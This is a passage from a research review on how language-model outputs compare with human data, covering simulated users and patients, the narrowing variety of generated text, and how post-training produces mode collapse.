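The simulation's design probably contributed to this. It tracks hunger, energy, safety and social contact, which all decline over time, and prioritises any that falls below a threshold. It doesn't track the need to earn a living, so the result is weak evidence about how well language models can represent working days.

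Agents that received typical routines from the same survey had a correlation of 0.912, but their prompts contained much of the answer. A fairer test used a separate survey of 603 people during a heatwave in July 2024. The correlation was 0.836 for agents with routines and 0.349 for those without.

Agents with and without routines both changed their behaviour less in the heat than real people did. Xia and colleagues report that the average change was 46.4% of the real one with routines and 20.6% without. These percentages measure the size of the change but not its direction. During the heatwave, the share of time spent on biological needs fell by 10.4 percentage points for real people and 6.7 points for agents with routines, but rose by 3.8 points for agents without them. Part of the real change may come from the switch between two surveys with different methods.

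### Single events or whole sessions

In Krüger, Sachdeva and Sobolev (2025), *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage*, GPT-4o wrote logs of one person's phone use over a day, with an app, a starting time and a duration in each row. The researchers ran four prompts twice each, and two of the prompts included a real log from one Android user. That user had opened 33 apps, while the generated logs contained 9 to 18. With the real log in the prompt, the five most used apps always matched the user's, but one log contained 42.3 hours of phone use in a day and two others left no time for sleep.

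Whether the timing looked realistic depended on the unit of analysis. When Krüger and colleagues compared the gaps between single log entries, none of the generated logs resembled the real data. They then grouped entries into sessions, starting a new session after every gap of at least a minute. With this grouping, one generated log, the one with 42.3 hours of use, had realistic gaps, mostly between 100 and 300 seconds.

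Choosing the unit is much like choosing bins, because all gaps under a minute disappear inside the sessions. An invented example shows how this can reverse a verdict:

| Gaps between entries | Under 1 minute | 1 to 5 minutes | Over 5 minutes | Overlap by entry | Overlap by session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real log | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Generated log A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.4 | 1 |
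| Generated log B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Log A has too little quick switching between apps, and log B has breaks that are too long. B looks better when individual entries are compared, but A looks better once entries are grouped into sessions. Merging bins can never make two datasets look more different, but grouping entries into sessions can, because it removes the short gaps and recalculates the shares of the remaining ones. A study of how people switch between apps should compare entries, while a study of how often they pick up their phones should compare sessions.

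### Simulated users of AI assistants

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. Short turns made up 29.0% of the human turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate, and changed its approach in 19.1%, compared with 8.4% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

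The study scores each behaviour by comparing the model's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's simulated customers were polite in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for real customers, which gives a score of 48 by this method. An overall index combines such scores with how well the simulators matched people's success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The behaviour scores measure idealisation better than variety. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of turns, the politeness score would be a perfect 100, even though real customers differ in how polite they are.

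These people were paid to act out a task and had no flight or refund of their own at stake, so real customers are probably less patient. In Kuaishou's customer service logs, Chen and colleagues found strong negative emotions that simulators rarely reproduced.

Simulated customers may also represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries did 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with Americans by 15.1 percentage points on average. The difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

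Part of this error would appear even with perfect simulators. If the agent normally succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, which would put the task in the hardest level. Repeating such tasks would produce more successes, whoever the customer was. But both groups of Americans drew on the same tasks, so this effect doesn't explain the difference between them.

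*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) avoids role-play by using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It compares what users wrote next with what a simulator writes at the same point. Its main measure is how much more often users object when the assistant challenges their opinion than when it endorses it. For example, real users might object 30% of the time after a challenge and 10% after an endorsement, while simulated users object 20% of the time in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the simulator matches the overall rate, but its users object just as often when the assistant endorses their opinion as when it challenges it.

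One GPT simulator tended to repeat its request instead of objecting. When it did object, its objections depended more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users.

A simulator can be too orderly in one respect and too varied in another. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared generated patients with people who play patients for medical training. Most models followed the clinician's words too closely. The generated speech had too few fillers and hesitations, but a more varied vocabulary than the human speech.

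### Generated patient records

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, used seven open models to generate 140,000 health records for 20 diseases. Women made up 97.3% of Qwen-14B's patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with 75.8% of real American patients. For hypertension, which is almost equally common in both sexes, Llama 2 13B made 95.7% of patients male. The collision ratios for sex are about 1.5 for multiple sclerosis and 1.8 for hypertension, so both are cases of mode collapse. The share of Hispanic patients was on average 12 percentage points too low. Larger models tended to write more complete records, but with more extreme demographic shares. All seven models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

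In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (November 2026), Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues tested three newer models on data from Japanese patients with hip fractures. They gave the models summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real records, including averages, standard deviations and category shares, but no correlations. They asked each model for 1,000 records with clinically plausible relationships between the variables.

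| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the means, in standard deviations | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in the correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |
| R² when predicting real patients' outcomes | 0.167 | −0.080 | 0.146 |

Weak correlations would differ by about 0.036 on average between two samples of 1,000 real records, so chance doesn't explain the errors. A statistical model trained on real records reached an R² of 0.262. GPT had the least accurate means but the best R². Each model produced only one dataset, so the ranking might change on another attempt.

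Not all the errors made the records more like textbook cases. GPT combined a certain type of fracture with a partial hip replacement in 4.4% of its records, a pairing absent from the real sample. The study also can't show whether models leave out patients' other illnesses without being prompted to include them, because the prompt gave the average score for these illnesses. *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (Lin, 2025) found that commercial models handled small sets of variables reliably but lost realistic distributions and correlations as the number of variables grew.

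Real records are also incomplete. Of the 23,843 hospital stays that met the other criteria, 49% lacked at least one of the 12 values, while none of the generated records had missing values. Momosaki and colleagues excluded the incomplete stays, so they compared the generated data with unusually complete hospital data.

The best evidence of textbook style in written records comes from *Almost Clinical* (2026). One of its authors, a professor of mental health nursing, found the patients' stories in generated mental health records mostly realistic. But the referral letters contained explanations that are unlikely in real ones, because clinicians don't have to explain their terms to colleagues the way a textbook does to students.

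### Whether base models are better simulators

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many of these failures come from choosing the wrong kind of model. An assistant told to play a user produces its interpretation of how a user ought to behave. Kang had base models and their post-trained versions write a person's next turn in conversations from Reddit and two collections of chatbot logs. The base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on all three, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

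Kang also measured how unpredictable each model found its own text and people's text. These are the results for Reddit, in nats per token:

| | Model's own text | People's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 1.19 | 4.45 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |

A perfect model would have the same value in both columns. The post-trained Qwen model wrote very predictable text and found people's text surprising, as one would expect from mode collapse. The base models made the opposite error. An imperfect model always finds text at least as unpredictable, on average, as it really is, so the true entropy of people's text is at most about 2.59 nats per Qwen token. The base model's own text had 3.05, which is over-dispersion. (The comparison is approximate, because the texts differ in length.)

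Base models had a smaller advantage when Kang compared what speakers do in a conversation, such as asking for or giving information. The square root of the JS divergence from human turns was 0.181 for Mistral's base model and 0.195 for its post-trained version.

Tests that give the simulated customer a goal are less favourable to this argument. UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to simulate users, scored 62.0 on the index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A model can do well on Kang's tests, which require only a plausible next turn, but do badly as a simulated customer, which has to remember an order number and pursue a refund to the end.

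### What logs cannot settle

Logged behaviour comes from a selected group of people. Amazon reviews come only from customers who write reviews, and the phone study followed one person. Chen and colleagues grouped Kuaishou users into clusters and kept the most typical user in each. They also deleted extremely long viewing times and interactions that a language model had flagged as harmful. Removing hate speech and violent content makes the real users look more polite than they were, so the true difference in tone between simulated and real users is probably larger than the published one.

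A log also doesn't contain everything that influenced a person. Someone may buy a phone because a friend recommended it over dinner, and a simulator would have no data on that conversation. Context matters in the Kuaishou data. When a Qwen model was given a user's own history, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits rare events) was 0.26. The score fell to 0.12 when the model was given no history or another user's history.

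Still, missing context can't explain all the errors. Three people with the same information as the models scored 56.1 on a sample of the Kuaishou tasks, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 on the full benchmark. Missing context also doesn't explain why the Amazon personas were so alike, just as vague personas don't explain why simulated survey answers vary too little.

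## Generated text compared with human text

Text has no ready-made answer categories, so researchers must choose which properties to measure before they can compare the distributions of generated and human text. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) measured sentence structure. They gave language models the first 256 words of real Wikipedia articles, the first 180 words of news articles, or only the titles of threads from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations, and had the models write the rest. Each generated text therefore had a human counterpart on the same subject, and the prompts were as varied as the real texts.

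The researchers measured five properties:

- the reading level of the whole article, calculated from words per sentence and syllables per word
- the number of different grammatical relations in a sentence, such as subject and object
- the depth of a sentence, meaning how many layers of phrases it has inside other phrases
- the Yngve score, which is high when a sentence branches to the left, for example because a whole clause serves as its subject
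- the number of different types of phrase in a sentence.

The standard deviation was lower in the text from Llama, Meta's open model, in 14 of the 15 combinations of property and source. The only exception was sentence depth on ELI5. In 12 combinations the human text had a long right tail of unusually high values, and this tail shrank in nine of them. The average shifted in 11 of the 15:

| Average in Llama's text | News | Wikipedia | ELI5 |
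| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading level | about the same | higher | lower |
| Grammatical relations | higher | about the same | higher |
| Sentence depth | higher | higher | about the same |
| Yngve score | lower | higher | lower |
| Types of phrase | higher | higher | about the same |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Ju and colleagues describe the four unchanged averages as slight increases, so the count of 11 isn't firm.)

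The researchers suggest that the models overshoot, making complex text more complex and simple text simpler. This would be a form of idealisation, because the generated articles would be more typical of their source than the real ones. The table supports their suggestion for Wikipedia, where four of the five averages rose. Support is weaker for ELI5, where two averages fell and one rose. The researchers also noticed that Llama 2 ended Wikipedia articles with essay-like conclusions and praise, such as calling the letter A "important and versatile".

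Length doesn't explain the narrowing. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the originals, and reading level varies less among long articles because it is averaged over more sentences. But on ELI5, Llama 3.3 wrote 311 words where people had written 1,047, and the reading level still varied less. The other four properties are measured on single sentences, so averaging over an article doesn't affect them.

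In this design, each model continued each text once, so the results can't show how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

### The same query, fifty times

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with real users' queries. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries, which have many acceptable answers, from the WildChat logs. More than half asked for creative writing, and 15% asked for ideas. The researchers gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 responses to each query from each model at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. They compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

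In 79% of model-query combinations, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, had an average of 0.81, and their descriptions of a set of iPhone cases shared several identical phrases. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, although this is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

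For each query, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses out of all 1,250. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model answered in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Responses to the same query had a similarity of 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to different queries. Jiang and colleagues note that the figure for different queries only gives a sense of the scale and isn't a matched baseline. Two people who answer the same question write about the same subject in similar words, so their answers would also be more similar than answers to different questions.

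Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, drew a stricter baseline from the original responses of 43 of the models. They compared responses to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of all pairs of responses to the same query exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but similarities above 0.8 were still two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas.

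The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional map of the responses showed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 2,150 original responses compared time to, and found that 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The responses therefore formed one large cluster with a long tail of rare metaphors, and were even more concentrated than the original description suggests.

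They repeated the test with 15 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. Of the 617 responses with a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Across all 12, the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, so the lack of variety persisted in newer models.

Even a share of 85% doesn't prove mode collapse, because the river has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity. If 85% of people also chose it, the models' share would match the human one. As with the digit 7 in the tests of random numbers, checking for mode collapse requires people's answers to the same prompt.

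### People and models with the same prompts

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 prompts in 13 languages to which about three volunteers each had already written replies. They collected 50 responses to every prompt from each of 23 open models and computed the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt:

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
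| --- | --- |
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Comparing the first row with the last is unfair, because one person who answered a prompt 50 times would repeat themselves too. It is fairer to compare different models with different people, and in 12 of the 13 languages the models' answers were more alike than the people's. The reverse was true in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 had a higher similarity than people did. The other eight all included one of two very small models, whose answers varied mostly because their text often became incoherent outside English.

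The models' answers were four times as long as the human ones. In a second embedding model, cutting every answer to 500 characters only reduced the gap between one model and different people from 0.143 to 0.134. A measure based on shared four-character sequences gave a similar result. But Davey and colleagues didn't repeat these checks for the comparison between different models, so length may account for part of the 0.093 gap there.

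Standard creativity tests largely avoid this problem because they require short answers in a fixed format. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three such tests to 102 people and 22 models. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an object, write a chain of associated words, and name ten words as unrelated as possible. To avoid counting near-copies, the main analysis included only one model from each of seven developers. Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but as a group they were much more similar to one another than people's were. Asking the models to be more creative increased the variety slightly, but people's answers still varied more.

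### What mixing models can achieve

If one model's answers are too alike, a natural remedy is to collect data from several models. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not produce real variety when the models give similar answers. The figures from Davey and colleagues allow an estimate of how much it helps. If a dataset draws equally on M models, two random answers to the same prompt come from the same model with probability 1/M, so

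average similarity = (1/M) × 0.857 + (1 − 1/M) × 0.750

| Number of models | 1 | 2 | 5 | 23 | No limit | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.657 |

Mixing models can therefore close about half the gap between one model and different people, and five models provide most of that benefit. Adding more similar models would not close the rest. Carefully chosen models that are unusually different from each other could close more of the gap than this average, as long as the differences don't come from incoherence.

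### A small gap on one measure and a large one on another

Some comparisons find generated text almost as varied as human text. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the average embedding distance is 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models. Most of the distances averaged are between answers to different questions, so this small difference is compatible with the much larger gaps above.

Pooling answers across prompts hides repetition even when a dataset has several answers per prompt. With 100 prompts used equally often, only about 1% of random pairs of answers share a prompt, so a gap of 0.2 within prompts changes the overall average by 0.002.

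The relative gap also depends on whether the score is expressed as a distance or a similarity. The human distance of 0.971 and the models' 0.951 differ by only 2%, but subtracting each from 1 gives similarities of 0.029 and 0.049, which makes the models' figure 1.7 times the human one.

Schaffelder and Gatt found a much clearer difference in vocabulary. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words V grows with the number of tokens n:

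V = K × n^β

A lower β means that new words become rare sooner. The fitted values were K = 12.51 and β = 0.618 for people, and K = 21.19 and β = 0.551 for Llama 3.1 8B. These curves give the following vocabularies:

| Tokens of text | People | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 3,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,700 | 43,100 |

Llama's vocabulary is 8% smaller than that of human text after 10,000 tokens and 32% smaller after a million. Each rare word adds one to the vocabulary but hardly changes the average distance between texts, so a lack of rare words can be obvious from vocabulary size without being visible in the average distance.

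However, these vocabulary sizes are for equal amounts of text, and Llama's answers were about three times as long as the human ones. A million tokens is roughly 12,700 human answers but 4,000 of Llama's. If Llama answered 12,700 questions, it would write about 3.2 million tokens and, based on its curve, use about 81,000 different words, which is more than people used in the same number of answers. The slower growth therefore shows less variety per token, but not necessarily less variety in a dataset with a fixed number of answers.

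### A million poems

Counting words in a much larger sample gives a better picture of what models can write but rarely do. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open models wrote 1.13 million English poems in 15 forms, such as sonnets and haiku, on 248 topics. Nineteen models wrote the requests, so the results don't depend on a single wording.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words and phrases were typical of particular models. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma models but in at most 2% of any other model's. Mistral's models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Poems by the same model shared more words than poems by different models on the same topic and in the same form. Mixing models would therefore make the wording more varied, even if the underlying ideas remained similar.

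The models produced many different rhymes but relied heavily on a small share of them. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. The most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 11.9% in a set of 1,442 published human poems. The most common 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 61% of word use in the models' poems and 24.9% in the human ones.

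Part of this difference comes from sample size. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger sample contains more rare words, so the top 1% includes more words. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as it roughly is in ordinary text, the top 1% accounts for 53% of word use in a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 62% in one of 100,000. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap. The human poems also weren't matched by form or topic, and they were written by published poets, who probably avoid stock rhymes more than most people do.

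Generated couplets varied more than generated haiku. Matthews and Hamilton divided the number of content words that two poems shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.159 for haiku and 0.082 for couplets. For two poems with ten different content words each, this would mean about 2.7 shared words in haiku and 1.5 in couplets. Human haiku may well be more alike than human couplets too, so the difference doesn't show that mode collapse is worse in haiku. Matthews and Hamilton's suggestion that unusual prompts can bring models close to human variety also still needs a test against human poems on the same prompts.

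### Characters called Elara

Names are easier to compare than whole stories because two names either match or don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects, given as words or pictures. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the names were drawn at random from a list of 14. The rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

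Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth records the researchers used, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. A collision probability can't exceed the share of the most common name, so it is at most 0.7% for the births. Leo alone contributes 0.166², or 2.8%, to the collision probability for the stories, so the collision ratio is at least about 4. Birth records are an imperfect reference because novelists don't choose names as parents do, but it is very unlikely that a sixth of the characters in French fiction are called Leo.

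Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested what makes the names more varied:

- Giving the objects as pictures instead of words reduced repetition in four of five model families, and by 42% to 90% in the Qwen models.
- Letting a model reason before writing didn't help, and neither did a general instruction to avoid clichéd names.
- Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names reduced repetition overall, but new favourites appeared, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. The share of English names that occur in US records fell from 52% to 20%, so the names became more varied but less realistic.

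The most effective method used a program to count names across stories. The model wrote each story with placeholders and proposed five sets of names, and the program chose a set without overused ones. The collision probability fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still real. The method works because the program has a record of the names used in earlier stories, which separate calls to the model lack.

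### Which findings depend on the design

The studies differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Prompt and topic | Length of generated text | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ju and colleagues | Same opening or title | Longer for news and Wikipedia, shorter for ELI5 | The original texts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Same query | Not matched | None |
| Davey and colleagues | Same prompt | Four times the human length, partly checked with shortened texts | About three people per prompt |
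| Schaffelder and Gatt | Same questions, one answer each | Three times the human length | Human answers to the same questions |
| Matthews and Hamilton | Same form and topic, varied wording | Not matched | 1,442 unmatched poems |
| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Five objects to include | Matters little for names | Birth records |

The narrower range of sentence structures in generated text is among the more robust findings, because it appears whether the generated texts are longer or shorter than the originals. The finding that one model's answers are more similar to each other than different people's answers is also robust. It holds in all 13 languages and under three embedding models, although Basque is a borderline case. There is also good evidence that different models' answers are more alike than different people's, but the size of the gap is uncertain because nobody has measured it for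 free-form answers of equal length. The vocabulary result is less robust, since it can reverse when the comparison uses equal numbers of answers instead of equal amounts of text.

None of these studies fully separates the effects of the model from those of the sampling settings. Jiang et al. and Davey et al. used top-p 0.9, which discards up to 10% of the probability at every token. If the discarded part averages 5%, then 99% of the 100-token texts that a model would write without top-p contain at least one token that top-p rules out. Top-p therefore causes some of the missing tail, but not all of it, because similarity stayed high when Jiang et al. used a different sampling method and raised the temperature to 2.

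Human answers for comparison are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered answers to three prompts from online workers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett removed suspected bots and also used answers that people had given in person before chatbots were common. If chatbots write some of the "human" answers, the human sample will look too much like the models' output, and the measured gap between the two will probably be too small.

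## How training narrows what a model produces

Post-training usually has two or three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to predict example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model rated one above the other. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, with a reward of, for example, 1 point for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

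Researchers disagree about which training stage causes mode collapse. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model's outputs more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras review this work in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They also cite researchers who attributed the loss of diversity to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks, the reward step in creative tasks, and preference tuning in stories.

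### The distribution that preference tuning aims for

Preference tuning usually relies on a reward R(y), which estimates how much people would like response y. A model that only maximised the reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to response y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the highest J is

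π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective shows why, because it turns J into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, aims for the same distribution.

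### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If this also applies to text, the reward includes a bonus for typical responses:

R(y) = r(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here r(y) is the response's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as the measure of how typical a response is. Since exp(α ln π₀(y) / β) equals π₀(y) to the power α/β, the best distribution becomes

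π*(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Among equally good responses, the factor containing r(y) is the same, so the trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. Raising the probabilities to the sixth power and rescaling them gives about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The effective number of alternatives (the inverse of the collision probability) falls from 2.6 to 1.1. For one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/6 would have the same effect.

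The exponent applies to complete responses, so the bias favours typical wording more than typical ideas. For example, half of a base model's metaphors for time might mention a river, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, while the other half are all the same sentence about a thief. Even an exponent of 2 would reduce the share that mention a river to 0.1%, because each river sentence is rare.

The derivation also assumes that preference tuning starts from the base model, but in practice it usually starts from a fine-tuned model. The result is then the fine-tuned model's probabilities multiplied by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β, which can still sharpen the distribution but isn't a simple power of it.

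### How strong the bias is

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters considered the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token under a base model.

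The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. A response with a typicality advantage of one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, so it won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The estimates from all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical correction for correctness, were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

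It would be wrong to insert 0.57 into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the test used the average per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the average is the total divided by 200, so the equivalent α is 0.57/200, or 0.00285. The table applies both values to the earlier shares:

| | Exponent | Response A | Response B | Response C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
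| Base model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| α = 0.00285, β = 0.1 | 1.03 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| α = 0.00285, β = 0.001 | 3.85 | 85.5% | 12.0% | 2.5% |

The measured bias could therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on β. If the responses differ in length, the bonus isn't a fixed multiple of the total log-probability, so the simple power law no longer holds.

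It is also unclear how much of the effect is bias. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other preference datasets, where the preferred response was the more probable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs. But they didn't match those pairs for correctness, and one dataset's ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

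The theory also can't explain all the narrowing, because some of it happens before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, continue poems, and measured diversity by the average embedding distance. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The largest drop came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity, as one would expect if the bias matters, but other properties of DPO could also have caused this.

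### Rewards that concentrate the optimum

Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even if raters have no bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the best distribution π*. Z cancels out, which leaves

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

A small difference in reward therefore has an exponential effect on probability. If two responses are equally probable at first and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.1 makes the better one 2.7 times as probable. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is about 10⁴³, so a perfectly trained model would in practice never give the slightly worse response.

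When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep their original ratio, whatever β is. A correct solution that was one-fifteenth as likely as another correct one stays one-fifteenth as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want all good responses to have high probability. But if the base model matches how often real people give each answer, keeping the ratios is right, and making all good answers equally common would be over-dispersion.

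Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum but doesn't reliably prevent concentration. The 2025 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the optimum as "often by construction unimodal". The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version argues more cautiously that, under common settings, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

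*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every response that the original model could produce. This appears to show that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would meet that condition and be useless to anyone who needs varied data.

### What happened in training runs

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B to return either 1 or 2 at random. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. All but one of the runs with this reward ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. When the researchers changed the reward to favour the rarer correct answer, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. This is causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the training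 and compared different rewards on the same task.

The result is more extreme than the formula predicts, however. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio between 1 and 2, so a model that started with some of each should end with some of each. The path that training takes can explain the difference. Consider a simplified model with one adjustable score θᵢ per answer, and probabilities πᵢ that come from these scores in the usual way. Training without a KL penalty changes each score in proportion to

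πᵢ (Rᵢ − average reward)

Suppose the model initially writes "1" in 40% of cases, "2" in 10% and something invalid in 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so the score for "1" rises four times as fast as the score for "2", although both earn the same reward. With very small training steps, the ratio of 1s to 2s grows from 4:1 to about 30:1 by the time 99% of answers are valid. A strong KL penalty would return the ratio to 4:1, but a weak one may have little effect before training stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it.

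*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why a weak KL penalty can be harmful. With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal model keeps all the original variety among valid answers and never gives an invalid one, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. Suppose it can either give varied answers that are valid 98% of the time, at a KL of 0.5 nats from the original model, or give one safe answer that is valid 99.9% of the time, at a KL of 5 nats. The safe answer has the higher J (expected reward minus β times the KL) whenever β is below about 0.004.

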